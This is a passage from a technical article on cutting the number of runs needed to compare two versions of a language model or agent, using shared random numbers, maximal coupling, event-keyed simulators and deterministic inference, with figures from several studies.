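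The experiments used Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three quantized copies of the largest, which store its numbers less precisely to save memory. The main test was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions that the models had to answer with a single letter. Each model answered every question with ten different seeds at a temperature of 0.7.

On college computer science questions, comparing the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models to within an error of about 3.4 points took 40% fewer samples with shared random numbers. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models. It disappeared for very different models, whose scores were almost uncorrelated even with shared numbers.

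The pattern was similar on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit copy gained from sharing random numbers, while many less similar pairs gained nothing. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared eight Qwen models with one another. Sharing saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of the pairs on the MMLU subject, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. HumanEval may have had the lowest percentage because it required a whole program rather than a letter or a number, although the tests differ in other ways too.

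These savings take almost no extra work. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library for running models, uses Gumbel-max, so an evaluator who controls the software can couple two models with a common vocabulary by giving them the same seed. However, sharing random numbers changes how often one model beats another in head-to-head judgments, which matters for some statistical claims but not for a difference in violation rates.

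*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effect on longer replies, of up to 768 tokens. It compared small language models with slightly retrained copies of themselves on open-ended requests, and a judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10. With 32 requests and 64 draws per request, it tested independent sampling, shared Gumbel noise, and a maximal coupling of whole replies. The maximal coupling follows the copying recipe above, but copies either the old model's entire reply or none of it.

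| Sampling method | Standard error, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard error, SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0308 | 0.0303 |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 0.0185 | 0.0107 |
| Maximal coupling of whole replies | 0.0099 | 0.0044 |

Squaring the ratios shows how much each method reduced the variance. Shared Gumbel noise reduced it by about 64% for Qwen and 88% for SmolLM2, and the maximal coupling reduced it by about 90% for Qwen and 98% for SmolLM2.

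However, these copies had gone through only eight very small training steps. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared a Qwen model with its own checkpoints after 10, 50 and 250 steps of reinforcement learning. At 16 draws per request, shared Gumbel noise reduced the variance of the three comparisons by only 23% to 32%, and the maximal coupling reduced it by 40% to 49%. An ordinary update to a commercial model involves far more training than even 250 steps, so the second experiment's figures are probably the better guide, and even they may be too high.

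Neither study tested agents that call tools over many steps. A 75% reduction would cut the 1,810 pairs in the file-deletion example to about 450, which is close to the theoretical limit, but there is no evidence yet that long agent runs can get near that limit.

### Identical responses need no score

Sharing random numbers can also reduce the amount of judging needed. When both versions give exactly the same response to a request, the evaluator can record a score difference of zero without running the judge, since any score would apply to both. The pair still counts toward the sample size, and dropping it would exaggerate the difference between the versions.

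Zhang and colleagues turned this into a procedure called Contrast-Aware Feedback Acquisition. It gives each response from the new version a weight of +1 and each response from the old version a weight of −1, adds up the weights of identical responses to the same request, and sends the judge only those whose total is not zero. Suppose three pairs of replies look like this:

| Pair | Old version | New version |
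|---|---|---|
| 1 | reply A | reply A |
| 2 | reply B | reply C |
| 3 | reply D | reply B |

Ordinary caching scores each distinct reply once, so it would need four scores. But A cancels within the first pair and B cancels between the second and third, so the average difference depends only on C and D. The standard error also depends on B, because B affects how much the individual differences vary, so an evaluator who wants an error bar needs three scores.

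In the experiment with small training steps, the procedure with maximal coupling of whole replies removed 55.8% of the scores still needed after caching for Qwen and 90.1% for SmolLM2. With shared Gumbel noise, it removed 4.4% and 39.7%. With independent sampling, it removed almost none, because two long replies rarely match word for word by chance.

In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the maximal coupling and the scoring procedure together reduced the total cost of generating and judging replies by 46.1% to 51.3% at the same precision threshold. Most of this reduction came from the coupling, which met the threshold with 8 draws per request, while independent sampling needed 16. Zhang and colleagues tried only 4, 8 and 16 draws and chose the threshold after the runs. Based on their figures for 16 draws, 8 coupled draws should be slightly less precise than 16 independent ones, so the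 reduction at exactly equal precision would be a little smaller.

On the same sets of replies, skipping unnecessary scoring reduced the number of scores needed by 60% to 80% when the only comparison was with the 10-step checkpoint. The reduction was 6% to 7% for the 250-step checkpoint and 3% to 4% for all three comparisons together. It fell to zero when the report also included the original model's average score, because every distinct reply then needs a score. This limits the method's use in safety evaluations, which usually report both violation rates as well as the difference between them. Scoring fewer replies is also harder with agents, because two transcripts match only if every token and every tool result is the same.

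Evaluators often compare more than two versions, such as a series of checkpoints. *Pairwise optimal coupling of multiple random variables* (2019) points out that a coupling can't in general be maximal for every pair at once. Suppose one version picks A or B with equal chance, another picks B or C, and a third picks A or C. Any two could be coupled to agree half the time, so maximal coupling of every pair would require agreement rates that add up to 150%. But no token is available to all three versions, so at most one pair can agree on each draw, and the rates can't add up to more than 100%.

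Wen (2026), in *Fast A/B/n Testing*, avoids this problem by arranging the versions in a tree and coupling each one maximally with its parent only. Versions that make the same choice along connected branches share a single score, and each version keeps its own distribution. The number of scores per round is one plus the number of branches on which parent and child disagree. In Wen's tests, this method achieved precision similar to that of separate testing with about 80% as many scores for 12 models on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two responses, and about 40% as many for six model and prompt combinations on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Each model's choices in these two tests were deterministic, so the reduction came from models making the same choices, not from shared sampling noise.

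## Matching random events in tools, environments and simulated users

An evaluator can also share random numbers between arms for events outside the model, such as which emails arrive in a simulated office or whether a colleague grants permission. This requires synchronization, meaning that each random number is used for the same event in both arms.

Two arms that start from the same seed can still get different random numbers for the same event. An ordinary pseudorandom generator produces its numbers in a fixed order, and each event uses the next one. If one arm uses an extra number, every later event in that arm gets a different number from its counterpart in the other arm.

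### One extra search

Suppose the file-deleting agent has to make room on a full disk. The simulator uses one generator for three kinds of event:

- A file search is slow if its number is above 0.9.
- After the searches, an email arrives. If its number is below 0.5, a colleague writes that the old backup is still needed. Otherwise it is a newsletter.
- The agent then asks an archive service to store the backup, and the request times out if its number is below 0.1.

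Both versions start from the same seed, but the new version searches twice and the old one only once.

| Random number | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | First search: normal | First search: normal |
| 0.91 | Email: newsletter | Second search: slow |
| 0.08 | Archive request: times out | Email: colleague's warning |
| 0.45 | (next event) | Archive request: succeeds |

The old version of the agent has a full disk, a failed request and no warning, while the new version has a warning and a working archive. If only the old version deletes the backup, the difference is probably due to luck.

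The average difference over many pairs is still correct, as it is with any coupling. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) makes this point about disease simulations, where the same problem is common. In its example, a vaccine protects one person, so the program no longer draws an incubation time for that person. The next person's infection check then uses the second number in the sequence instead of the third. Vaccinating the first person can therefore seem to infect the second, even though the model doesn't connect them. Such shifts lower the covariance, sometimes below zero, so the evaluator loses some or all of the variance reduction.

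### Separate streams

The simplest remedy is to give each source of randomness its own random number generator. In the example, the second search would draw from the search generator, so the email and the archive request would get the same numbers as in the other arm. *OSCC* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, similarly separates the random draws for a player's choices from those for the game's chance events.

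Resetting the random number generators at fixed points also helps. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), every method starts each episode with the generators and the environment reset to the same episode seed, so a mismatch in one episode can't carry over into the next.

Within a stream, the order of events still matters. If the new version queries the archive service for free space before sending the backup, the query uses up the random number meant for the backup. The evaluator could give queries and transfers separate streams, but as Buffalo and colleagues point out, this requires foreseeing every way the arms might diverge.

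### Computing each number from its event

A stronger remedy does away with the order altogether. The simulator computes each random number from the seed and a name for the event:

U = g(seed, event)

The function g always returns the same number for the same inputs, and its results for different inputs look like independent draws between 0 and 1. The seed identifies one pair of runs. The event name might combine the scenario, turn, component and purpose, as in "scenario 17, turn 4, inbox, type of email". Buffalo and colleagues cite one such generator that takes about twice as long as a standard one and another that is 5% faster. Both take trivial time compared with a call to a language model.

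Buffalo and colleagues call the resulting property execution invariance. A program has this property if, when both arms start from the same seed, every event that occurs in both uses the same random number in each, regardless of what happened earlier in either run.

Two versions of an agent can get different outcomes from the same random number. Suppose the new version sends its archive request at a busy hour, when 20% of requests time out instead of 10%. If the number is 0.15 for both versions, only the new version's request times out. The agent's choice of when to send the request caused this difference, so the comparison should include it.

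### Deciding which events are the same

A turn number works well in the name of an event that the simulator schedules, such as an email due at turn 4, but badly for the archive request, because an extra search moves that request to the next turn. "Archive service, store request, first attempt" is a better name. Buffalo and colleagues advise leaving out of the name anything that the change under study could alter incidentally.

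Names can also be too coarse. If the name leaves out the attempt number, a request that times out once will time out on every retry. The agent then faces a permanently broken service instead of an unreliable one, which may change both versions' violation rates. This is a worse mistake than letting the draws get out of order, which reduces precision but leaves the average difference correct.

Things created during a run also need stable names. If the simulator numbers helper agents in order of creation, one extra helper changes the names of all later ones. Buffalo and colleagues solve the same problem for children born during a simulation by deriving each child's identifier from the parent's identifier and the child's birth order. A helper agent can be named the same way, for example as "second helper started by the main agent".

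Random events can sometimes reasonably be matched in more than one way. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient whose appointment is with one health worker in the first arm and a different one in the second. The modeler can attach the chance of infection to the appointment, so that both arms share a random number, or to the particular pair of people, so that they don't. A timeout could likewise be attached to the first request sent to the archive or to the request to store a particular file. The first choice matches more events when the versions handle different files, but it assumes that the random draw doesn't depend on which file is sent.

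Some events will occur in only one arm. If only the new version writes to a colleague, the colleague's reply has no counterpart. The function still supplies a number for the reply, without changing the numbers for other events. The evaluator should keep such pairs of runs in the analysis, because dropping them would remove many of the runs in which the update changed the agent's behavior most.

### Checking the match

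Buffalo and colleagues suggest a placebo check. The modeler adds an ineffective vaccine, which makes the program draw extra random numbers without changing the rules of the simulated disease. If the outcomes differ from those without the vaccine, the two runs aren't using the same random numbers for the same events. Identical outcomes don't prove that the numbers match, since different numbers can lead to the same result.

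To run this check on an agent test, the evaluator would have to replace the language model with a fixed script, because a real model might react to the results of an extra search. The script runs twice with the same seed, once with an additional harmless search, and every email, timeout and user decision should be the same in both runs. Comparing the random numbers used for each event would also catch mismatches that did not change an outcome.

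Once the real models are running, a log of event names shows how many events the arms share. *Common Random Numbers*, a guide to the simulation library CompetingClocks, recommends counting the events in a new run that have no recorded match. A high count suggests that sharing random numbers will do little to reduce variance. The guide's final test compares the variance of the results with and without common random numbers.

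### Savings in disease models

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) measured how much synchronization saves when a simulation follows thousands of individual people. Both the synchronized program and the baseline used the same seed in both arms, but the baseline drew every random number from one generator. The measured savings therefore come from matching events, beyond any that come from sharing a seed.

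Their method gives each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers, which the program moves to a predetermined point at every time step. Each simulated person has a fixed position in the list of numbers drawn from a stream. A newborn's position comes from one of the parent's random numbers, so an extra birth elsewhere doesn't change that position.

Klein and colleagues tried this on three models: one of a program to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth, one of a vaccine in an epidemic, and one of the continuation of a male circumcision program against HIV.

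| Comparison | Reduction in simulations needed |
|---|---|
| Maternal deaths, program covers 10% | 38-fold |
| Maternal deaths, program covers 90% | 3-fold |
| Epidemic, vaccine covers 5% | more than 10-fold |
| Epidemic, vaccine covers 90% | about 20% |
| HIV infections averted after 5 years | 24-fold |
| HIV infections averted after 20 years | 2.3-fold |
| HIV infections averted after 50 years | 1.4-fold |

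The savings were largest when the intervention had reached few people. A program that covers 10% of births leaves most simulated lives unchanged, so their outcomes cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. In the HIV model, the effects spread from person to person until they reached most of the population, and by then two matched runs had much less in common.

Matching also removed some absurd results. The model's rules allowed the childbirth program to save lives but not to cause deaths. With a single random number generator, noise could hide this benefit or make the program look harmful. With matched events, the program saved lives in every pair of runs.

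Long agent runs may behave more like the HIV model after 50 years than after 5, because an early difference can spread through the whole run. If so, matching events would help most in short runs and in scenarios where the decision to break the rule comes soon after the random event.

### An economic simulator with 22 seeds

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested plain seed sharing, without event names, in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households learned their behavior by trial and error. Sharma ran the economy with and without a universal basic income on each of 22 seeds, for 44 runs in all. Sharma repeated the comparison under three government goals: high GDP per person, low inequality, or both.

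Across seeds, the outcomes with and without the basic income correlated at 0.68 to 0.99. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0 meaning perfect equality. When the government pursued both goals, the 95% intervals for the effect of the basic income were as follows.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired interval | Unpaired interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
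| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
| GDP per person (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

The paired and unpaired intervals come from the same 44 runs. Across all three goals, the paired intervals excluded zero for four of twelve effects, while the unpaired intervals excluded zero for none. The paired interval for GDP per person was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one, but it still included zero.

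Sharma expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of unpaired runs that would give the same precision as r paired ones:

r_eff = r × (σ₁² + σ₀²) / (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)

Here σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the outcome in the two arms, and ρ is the correlation between paired outcomes. The fraction is the variance of the difference without pairing divided by its variance with pairing. If the arms have equal variances, the formula simplifies to r/(1 − ρ). At Sharma's lowest correlation, 44 paired runs gave the same precision as about 138 unpaired runs, and at the highest, the same precision as more than 6,000.

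With only 22 seeds, these figures are uncertain. A standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.68 extends from about 0.36 to 0.86, so the 44 runs could be equivalent to anywhere from 70 to 300 unpaired runs. The largest multiples are also impossible for rare yes-or-no outcomes. With violation rates of 5% and 7%, the correlation between single runs can't exceed 0.84, and even the best possible coupling makes each run equivalent to only 5.7 unpaired runs.

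Sharma studied only one simulator and one policy change, and the high correlations may have a cause specific to that setup. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the learning process toward one of a few tax regimes, and that adding a basic income seldom changes which one. Tests of already trained language models involve no learning process for the seed to influence. Sharma also notes that correlations may be weaker when the seed leaves much of the randomness uncontrolled, as is usual with language agents.

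### What an evaluator can key in an agent test

The table sorts the random inputs of a typical agent test by whether an evaluator can compute them from a seed and an event name.

| Source of chance | Can the evaluator key it? |
|---|---|
| Starting files, messages and account data | Yes |
| Scheduled emails, price changes and outages | Yes, by event and simulated time |
| Faults and delays in simulated tools | Yes, by tool, request and attempt |
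| The order in which simulated people act | Yes |
| A simulated user's goals, knowledge and decisions | Yes, if the simulator draws them separately from the wording |
| A simulated user's wording and a judge model's verdict | Partly, if the evaluator runs those models |
| The tested model's tokens | Partly, if the evaluator controls the sampler |
| Rounding differences on a company's servers | Usually not |
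| Live websites and outside services | No, unless the evaluator replaces them with simulations or recordings |

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) addresses two inputs that are easy to miss, the order in which items arrive and the hash seed, a hidden setting that can change the order in which a program lists its data. Putting the items in a keyed order removes the influence of both, as long as neither reaches the model by another route. In the same study, seeding the model itself did not fully remove variation between runs. On a server that processed requests in batches, rerunning four agents with the same seed changed 1.4% to 6.3% of the verdicts, compared with 6.7% to 15.1% for a new seed.

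Simulated users are harder to match because they respond to what the agent writes. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) simulates the user with a language model at temperature 0.7 and uses one fixed seed for the agent, the user and the branching of conversations. But if two versions of an agent phrase a question differently, the user model computes different probabilities, and the same random numbers may produce a different answer.

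An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by separating the simulated user's decisions from the wording of its replies. For example, the simulator could compute a number for "user, first request to delete the backup", use it to decide whether the user agrees, and then have the user model write a reply that expresses that decision. Both versions of the agent would get the same decision however they worded the request. This makes the simulation somewhat less realistic, because the evaluator has to set the probability of agreement, and a more persuasive agent has no better chance of getting it unless the evaluator builds that in.

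### Language agents in seeded worlds

In several 2026 studies, seeds fixed the simulated world while the language models sampled freely. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) studied teams of language models that defended an area against intruders while communicating over an unreliable network. Whether a message got lost depended only on the seed, the link and the round, which is a form of event keying. Starting positions also matched, but the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so matched episodes diverged once the models gave different answers.

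Intruders got through in 32% of episodes against teams with a central commander and in 15% against teams that divided the work by auction. Ullah and colleagues averaged the eight paired differences for each of 30 seeds and used those 30 averages to calculate a 95% interval of 9 to 24 points for the difference. Two groups of 240 unrelated episodes with the same breach rates would give an interval about as wide. This rough comparison ignores the similarity of episodes with the same seed, but it gives no sign that sharing the world greatly reduced the number of episodes needed.

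Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, studied 15 language-model traders in a simulated market. In their first experiments, the seed fixed the traders' cash, shares, instructions and turn order, but not the models' sampling. Mistral traders placed orders 74.7% of the time when an announcement of layoffs included explanations as well as facts, and 14.0% of the time when it included only facts. With explanations, they placed more orders in 28 of the 30 matched pairs and the same number in the other two. An effect that large is detectable despite almost any noise, unlike a 2-point shift in violations.

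The two arms of that experiment had the same setup until the announcement, so any earlier difference between them came from randomness that the seed didn't control. Li and Bandyopadhyay therefore describe their estimates as differences between matched configurations, with some sampling noise remaining. A single pair doesn't show what the same traders would have done with the same history but a different announcement.

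Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, apply the same reasoning to an agent that works from notes about a changing world. In one matched pair, the required setting for the same item changed at step 641 in both arms. The agent that prioritized its rechecks by their expected value learned in time that the setting had changed, while the one that rechecked without priorities used the old setting and failed. Because the models' sampling was still random, this pair only illustrates how the method can help. The evidence for it is an average gain of 10.0 points over five seeds, with a paired 95% interval of 8.6 to 11.4. Wu and colleagues note that a rerun would reproduce each seed's world but not the results of individual runs.

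All three studies matched worlds to make their comparisons fair and were not designed to measure how much matching reduces the number of pairs needed. Under the variance formula, a scenario combined with a world seed acts like a more detailed scenario, so sharing the world can remove only the part of the within-scenario noise that comes from the world. In the file-deletion example, within-scenario noise makes up 0.0906 of the total variance. If emails, timeouts and other world events cause a third of that noise, and the update has the same effect in every version of a scenario's world, sharing those events reduces the number of pairs needed from 1,810 to about 1,220. If they cause only a tenth, the number falls to about 1,630.

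Before building an elaborate simulator, an evaluator can estimate how much of the noise comes from random events in the simulated world. For a sample of scenarios, the evaluator runs the old version of the agent several times in each of a few seeded worlds. If its violation rate hardly varies between worlds, most of the noise comes from the model's own sampling, and matching events will reduce the noise only slightly.

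## When shared randomness stops helping or does harm

Sharing random numbers can fail in two ways. The two versions' outcomes may be uncorrelated within each scenario, which makes the comparison no more precise than with separate draws and wastes some effort. Or they may be negatively correlated, which makes the comparison less precise than with separate draws. Fading correlation is the bigger problem for long agent runs. Negative correlation can do only limited damage when misbehavior is rare.

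### When one draw has opposite effects

Sharing randomness helps when a draw that raises one system's outcome also raises the other's. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) identifies monotonicity and continuity as properties that make this happen.

Monotonicity means that raising a random input never lowers the outcome in either system. Two outcomes that both rise with the same independent random numbers can't have a negative covariance. Glasserman and Yao's simplest example is a queue with one server, where the nth customer leaves at

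departure(n) = service time(n) + max(arrival(n), departure(n − 1))

In a queue, a longer service time can delay departures but never make them earlier, whether the server is fast or slow. Two queues simulated with the same random numbers therefore tend to run late together.

Continuity means that a small change to a system causes only a small change in its outcome when the random numbers stay the same. The variance of the difference in outcomes then shrinks toward zero as the two systems become more alike, which doesn't happen with separate draws. For some queues, Glasserman and Yao prove that this variance shrinks with the square of the change, so smaller differences need no more runs to detect. With yes-or-no outcomes, smaller differences need more pairs to detect, even under the best possible coupling. Under that coupling, halving the difference in violation rates from 2 points to 1 roughly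 doubles the number of pairs needed, from 385 to about 780, while with independent runs the number needed roughly quadruples.

Language agents don't reliably have either property. Tokens have no natural order from harmless to harmful, and a tiny change in one probability can change which token is sampled and alter the rest of the run.

Glasserman and Yao advise analysts to look at what happens when events change order. In one example, two classes of customer share a queue. If the first class arrives sooner, its customers leave sooner but delay the second class. Common random numbers may then increase the variance of a comparison between systems with different arrival patterns. They are still guaranteed to reduce the variance if both classes have the same distribution of service times and the analyst counts all departures together.

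Heidelberger and Iglehart (1978) showed in *Comparing Stochastic Systems Using Regenerative Simulation with Common Random Numbers* that sharing random numbers makes the covariance between two systems' outcomes negative when the outcome rises with the random inputs in one system and falls in the other. In their simulations, sharing reduced the variance substantially for several kinds of queue but, to their surprise, only slightly for two inventory policies.

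Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found an inventory model in which giving two policies the same random inputs made their results negatively correlated, which increased the variance of the estimated difference between them. They also found that giving each input its own random number stream, shared across policies, usually reduced variance the most.

Reorder rules show how such a reversal can happen. Suppose one shop reorders when its stock falls below 20 items and another when it falls below 30. After a quiet Monday both have 31 left, so neither reorders and both run low by Friday. After a busier Monday both have 25 left. The extra demand makes the second shop reorder, so its shelves are full on Friday, while the first shop doesn't reorder and runs out even sooner.

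An agent can reverse the effect of a random draw by wording a question differently. Suppose each version asks itself a yes-or-no question before deciding whether to delete a backup. The old version asks whether the backup is still needed and deletes it if the answer is "no", which happens 5% of the time. The new version asks whether the backup is safe to delete and deletes it if the answer is "yes", which happens 7% of the time. Both use shared Gumbel noise, which gives a maximal coupling when there are only two options. A draw that strongly favors "no" therefore produces a "no" in both, so the old version deletes the backup and the new version keeps it.

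| Share of draws | Old version: "Still needed?" | New version: "Safe to delete?" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No, so it deletes | No, so it keeps |
| 88% | Yes, so it keeps | No, so it keeps |
| 7% | Yes, so it keeps | Yes, so it deletes |

Both versions would delete the backup in 0.35% of pairs with separate draws, but in none with shared draws. Sharing therefore raises the proportion of discordant pairs from 11.3% to 12%, and the evaluator needs 2,347 pairs instead of 2,210. Events in the simulated world can have the same effect. For example, a disk alert might make one version rush and the other ask for help.

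The damage is small because violations are rare. At worst, the two versions never break the rule together, and the comparison then needs 2,347 pairs at these rates. That is 30% more than the 1,810 needed when both versions face the same scenarios with separate draws. The correlation can't fall below about −0.06 here, and the −0.2 in the earlier illustration would require a more common behavior or a numerical score. For a behavior that occurs half the time, a perfect negative correlation would double the variance of the estimated difference compared with independent runs.

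With shared random numbers, Gumbel-max sampling makes two versions at least as likely to pick the same token at a given step as separate draws would. In the formula given earlier for the chance that both pick token i, the sum is at most 1/p(i) + 1/q(i) − 1. This never exceeds 1/(p(i)q(i)), so the chance is at least p(i)q(i), its value with separate draws. Sharing can do harm once the texts differ and the same token means different things in each.

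An evaluator can compute each step's random numbers from the seed and the whole text so far. The two versions then share random numbers while their texts match and use unrelated ones afterward. This rules out harm from shared token draws after the texts diverge, but it also gives up any benefit from sharing them.

Combining common random numbers with antithetic variates can also create unwanted negative correlation. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* found this for a pair of simulated systems. It also found that neither method alone nor the combination was always best.

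### How soon two runs part

The repeated attempts at SWE-Bench Verified described earlier also show how quickly agent runs diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two agent programs at two temperature settings. They compared runs of the same agent on the same bug and recorded the first token at which the transcripts differed.

| Model | Median first difference, normal temperature | Median first difference, temperature 0 |
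|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Token 5 | Token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | Token 9 | Token 32 |

For DeepSWE-preview at its normal temperature, token 5 was about 0.5% of the way through the run.

These runs did not share a seed, so the figures for normal temperature show how quickly independent sampling makes runs diverge. Runs with a shared seed should diverge later. The figures for temperature 0 are more worrying for coupling, because two runs of the same model still diverged within a few dozen tokens even though always taking the most likely token leaves no sampling noise to share.

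At temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a bug in the web framework Django matched for 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one run planned to search for a particular class, and the other planned to check the source code. The first looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. The runs diverged before either had called a tool, so a change in the environment can't explain the difference.

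Two versions of an agent also part because their probabilities differ. If coupled versions have a chance d of picking different tokens at each step, the chance that their texts still match after L tokens is

(1 − d)^L

| Chance of disagreement per token | Identical after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

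A disagreement rate of 0.1% is already very low. With Gumbel-max sampling, it requires the two versions' next-token distributions to have a total variation distance of roughly 0.05% to 0.1%. Real disagreement rates vary from step to step, since the next token is nearly certain at most steps and uncertain at a few. When the rates are small, the chance that the two runs stay identical depends mainly on the sum of the rates over the run.

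To see what this does to the sample size, suppose that a share s of pairs stays identical to the end, and that the outcomes of the other pairs are independent once the scenario is fixed. Suppose also that whether a pair parts has nothing to do with whether the old version breaks the rule. If a is the old version's violation rate in a scenario, the covariance that sharing adds there is

s × a(1 − a)

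In the file-deletion example, a(1 − a) averages 0.0375 across scenarios. If 37% of pairs stay identical, sharing randomness reduces the number of pairs the evaluator needs from about 1,810 to about 1,270. If only 0.005% stay identical, the evaluator still needs about 1,810.

Once two texts diverge, they rarely match token for token again. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens per answer. In the plotted answers, hundreds of tokens commonly matched before the first difference, but for most requests close to zero matched between the first difference and the second. An extra word can misalign two texts without changing their meaning, so this doesn't measure how often the answers differed in meaning.

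### Why outcomes can agree after the texts differ

The 1,270 figure may be pessimistic, because the shared beginning of a run can determine much of what follows. Suppose both versions delete the backup 20% of the time in some scenario. With separate draws, exactly one of them deletes it in 32% of pairs. Now suppose the agent writes a plan in its first 100 tokens, and a quarter of plans include clearing out old backups. An agent with such a plan deletes the backup 80% of the time, and an agent without one never does.

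If the two versions share the plan and nothing else, both delete the backup in 16% of pairs (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly one deletes it in 8%. With a 0.1% chance of disagreement per token, about 90% of pairs would share the whole plan, so discordant pairs would fall from 32% to roughly 10%, even if the two transcripts in every pair differed by the end.

The reply experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence for this effect. In their test with very small training steps, shared Gumbel noise cut the variance for the Qwen model by 64%. Yet fewer than one pair of replies in ten matched word for word, judging by how many scores the evaluator could skip, so most of the reduction must have come from pairs with different texts but similar scores. These were single replies, and two runs of an agent that calls tools can diverge much further. The Django case shows how a small difference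 in wording can lead to opposite results.

Runs of the same scenario tend to agree even without shared random numbers, so evaluators can easily give the random numbers too much credit. With the agent program R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview fixed bugs in 34.4% of attempts, and five attempts at the same bug all succeeded 15.5% of the time. If every bug had been equally hard, that would have happened only about 0.5% of the time. These runs shared no seeds, so the extra agreement came from some bugs being easier than others, which pairing by scenario already takes into account. To measure what shared seeds add, an evaluator has to compare pairs that share both a scenario and a seed with pairs that share only a scenario.

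### Why the same seed can give a different run

Even two runs of the same model with the same seed can diverge, because the arithmetic may differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The same request to a language model can get slightly different probabilities from one minute to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traced the difference to kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. To run fast, kernels add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests the server is processing together, and that number depends on other people's requests. The paper ruled out a common explanation, that the chip's many processors finish their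 work in an unpredictable order, by showing that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

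The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so at most about 8% of pairs of answers could have matched. That corresponds to an average disagreement rate of at least 0.25% per token for this request, more than the 0.1% assumed above. With shared Gumbel noise, rounding can likewise change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size or the number or type of GPUs can significantly change a model's responses. Small rounding differences early in a response had especially large effects in models that reason at length before answering. Evaluators sharing seeds should therefore run both arms on the same hardware and software.

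Rounding doesn't necessarily eliminate the benefit of a shared seed, though. In the study of four agents mentioned earlier, rerunning with the same seed on a batching server changed fewer verdicts than rerunning with a new seed.

### What reproducible serving costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The lab had to change normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens). For attention, the new kernel splits long texts into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the new kernels and 26 without them. It had taken 55 seconds with an earlier version of the attention kernel.

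LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, that builds on this work. But when Gond and colleagues added one request that needed reproducible output to a group of ten ordinary ones, SGLang produced 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 for the same eleven requests without the deterministic mode.

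Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in fixed-shape batches and discards any that don't match. The overhead grows with the share of requests that need reproducible output, so the system suits a company that audits a few requests better than an evaluator with coupled runs, who needs every request to be reproducible.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes the few values that control which kernels a server uses and with what settings. Many fast kernels already give the same result at any batch size, but the server otherwise switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the batch changes. Detent's time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and another serving program, vLLM. When every request needed reproducible output, LLM-42 took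 about four to five times as long as Detent.

Xin and colleagues also tested seeded sampling, which coupled runs require. At temperature 1, each of three models exactly reproduced all 512 of its answers to math problems when the batches changed, and throughput was 84% to 92% of the standard server's. SGLang's deterministic mode failed a similar test whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method. In an agent evaluation, that request could come from a judge model running at temperature 0 on the same server.

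*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but fixes the shape of the batch, padding each request to fill a row of fixed width. When the other requests in the batch changed, the answer stayed the same in only 52.59% of comparisons with ordinary batching, but in all of them with BlockLock.

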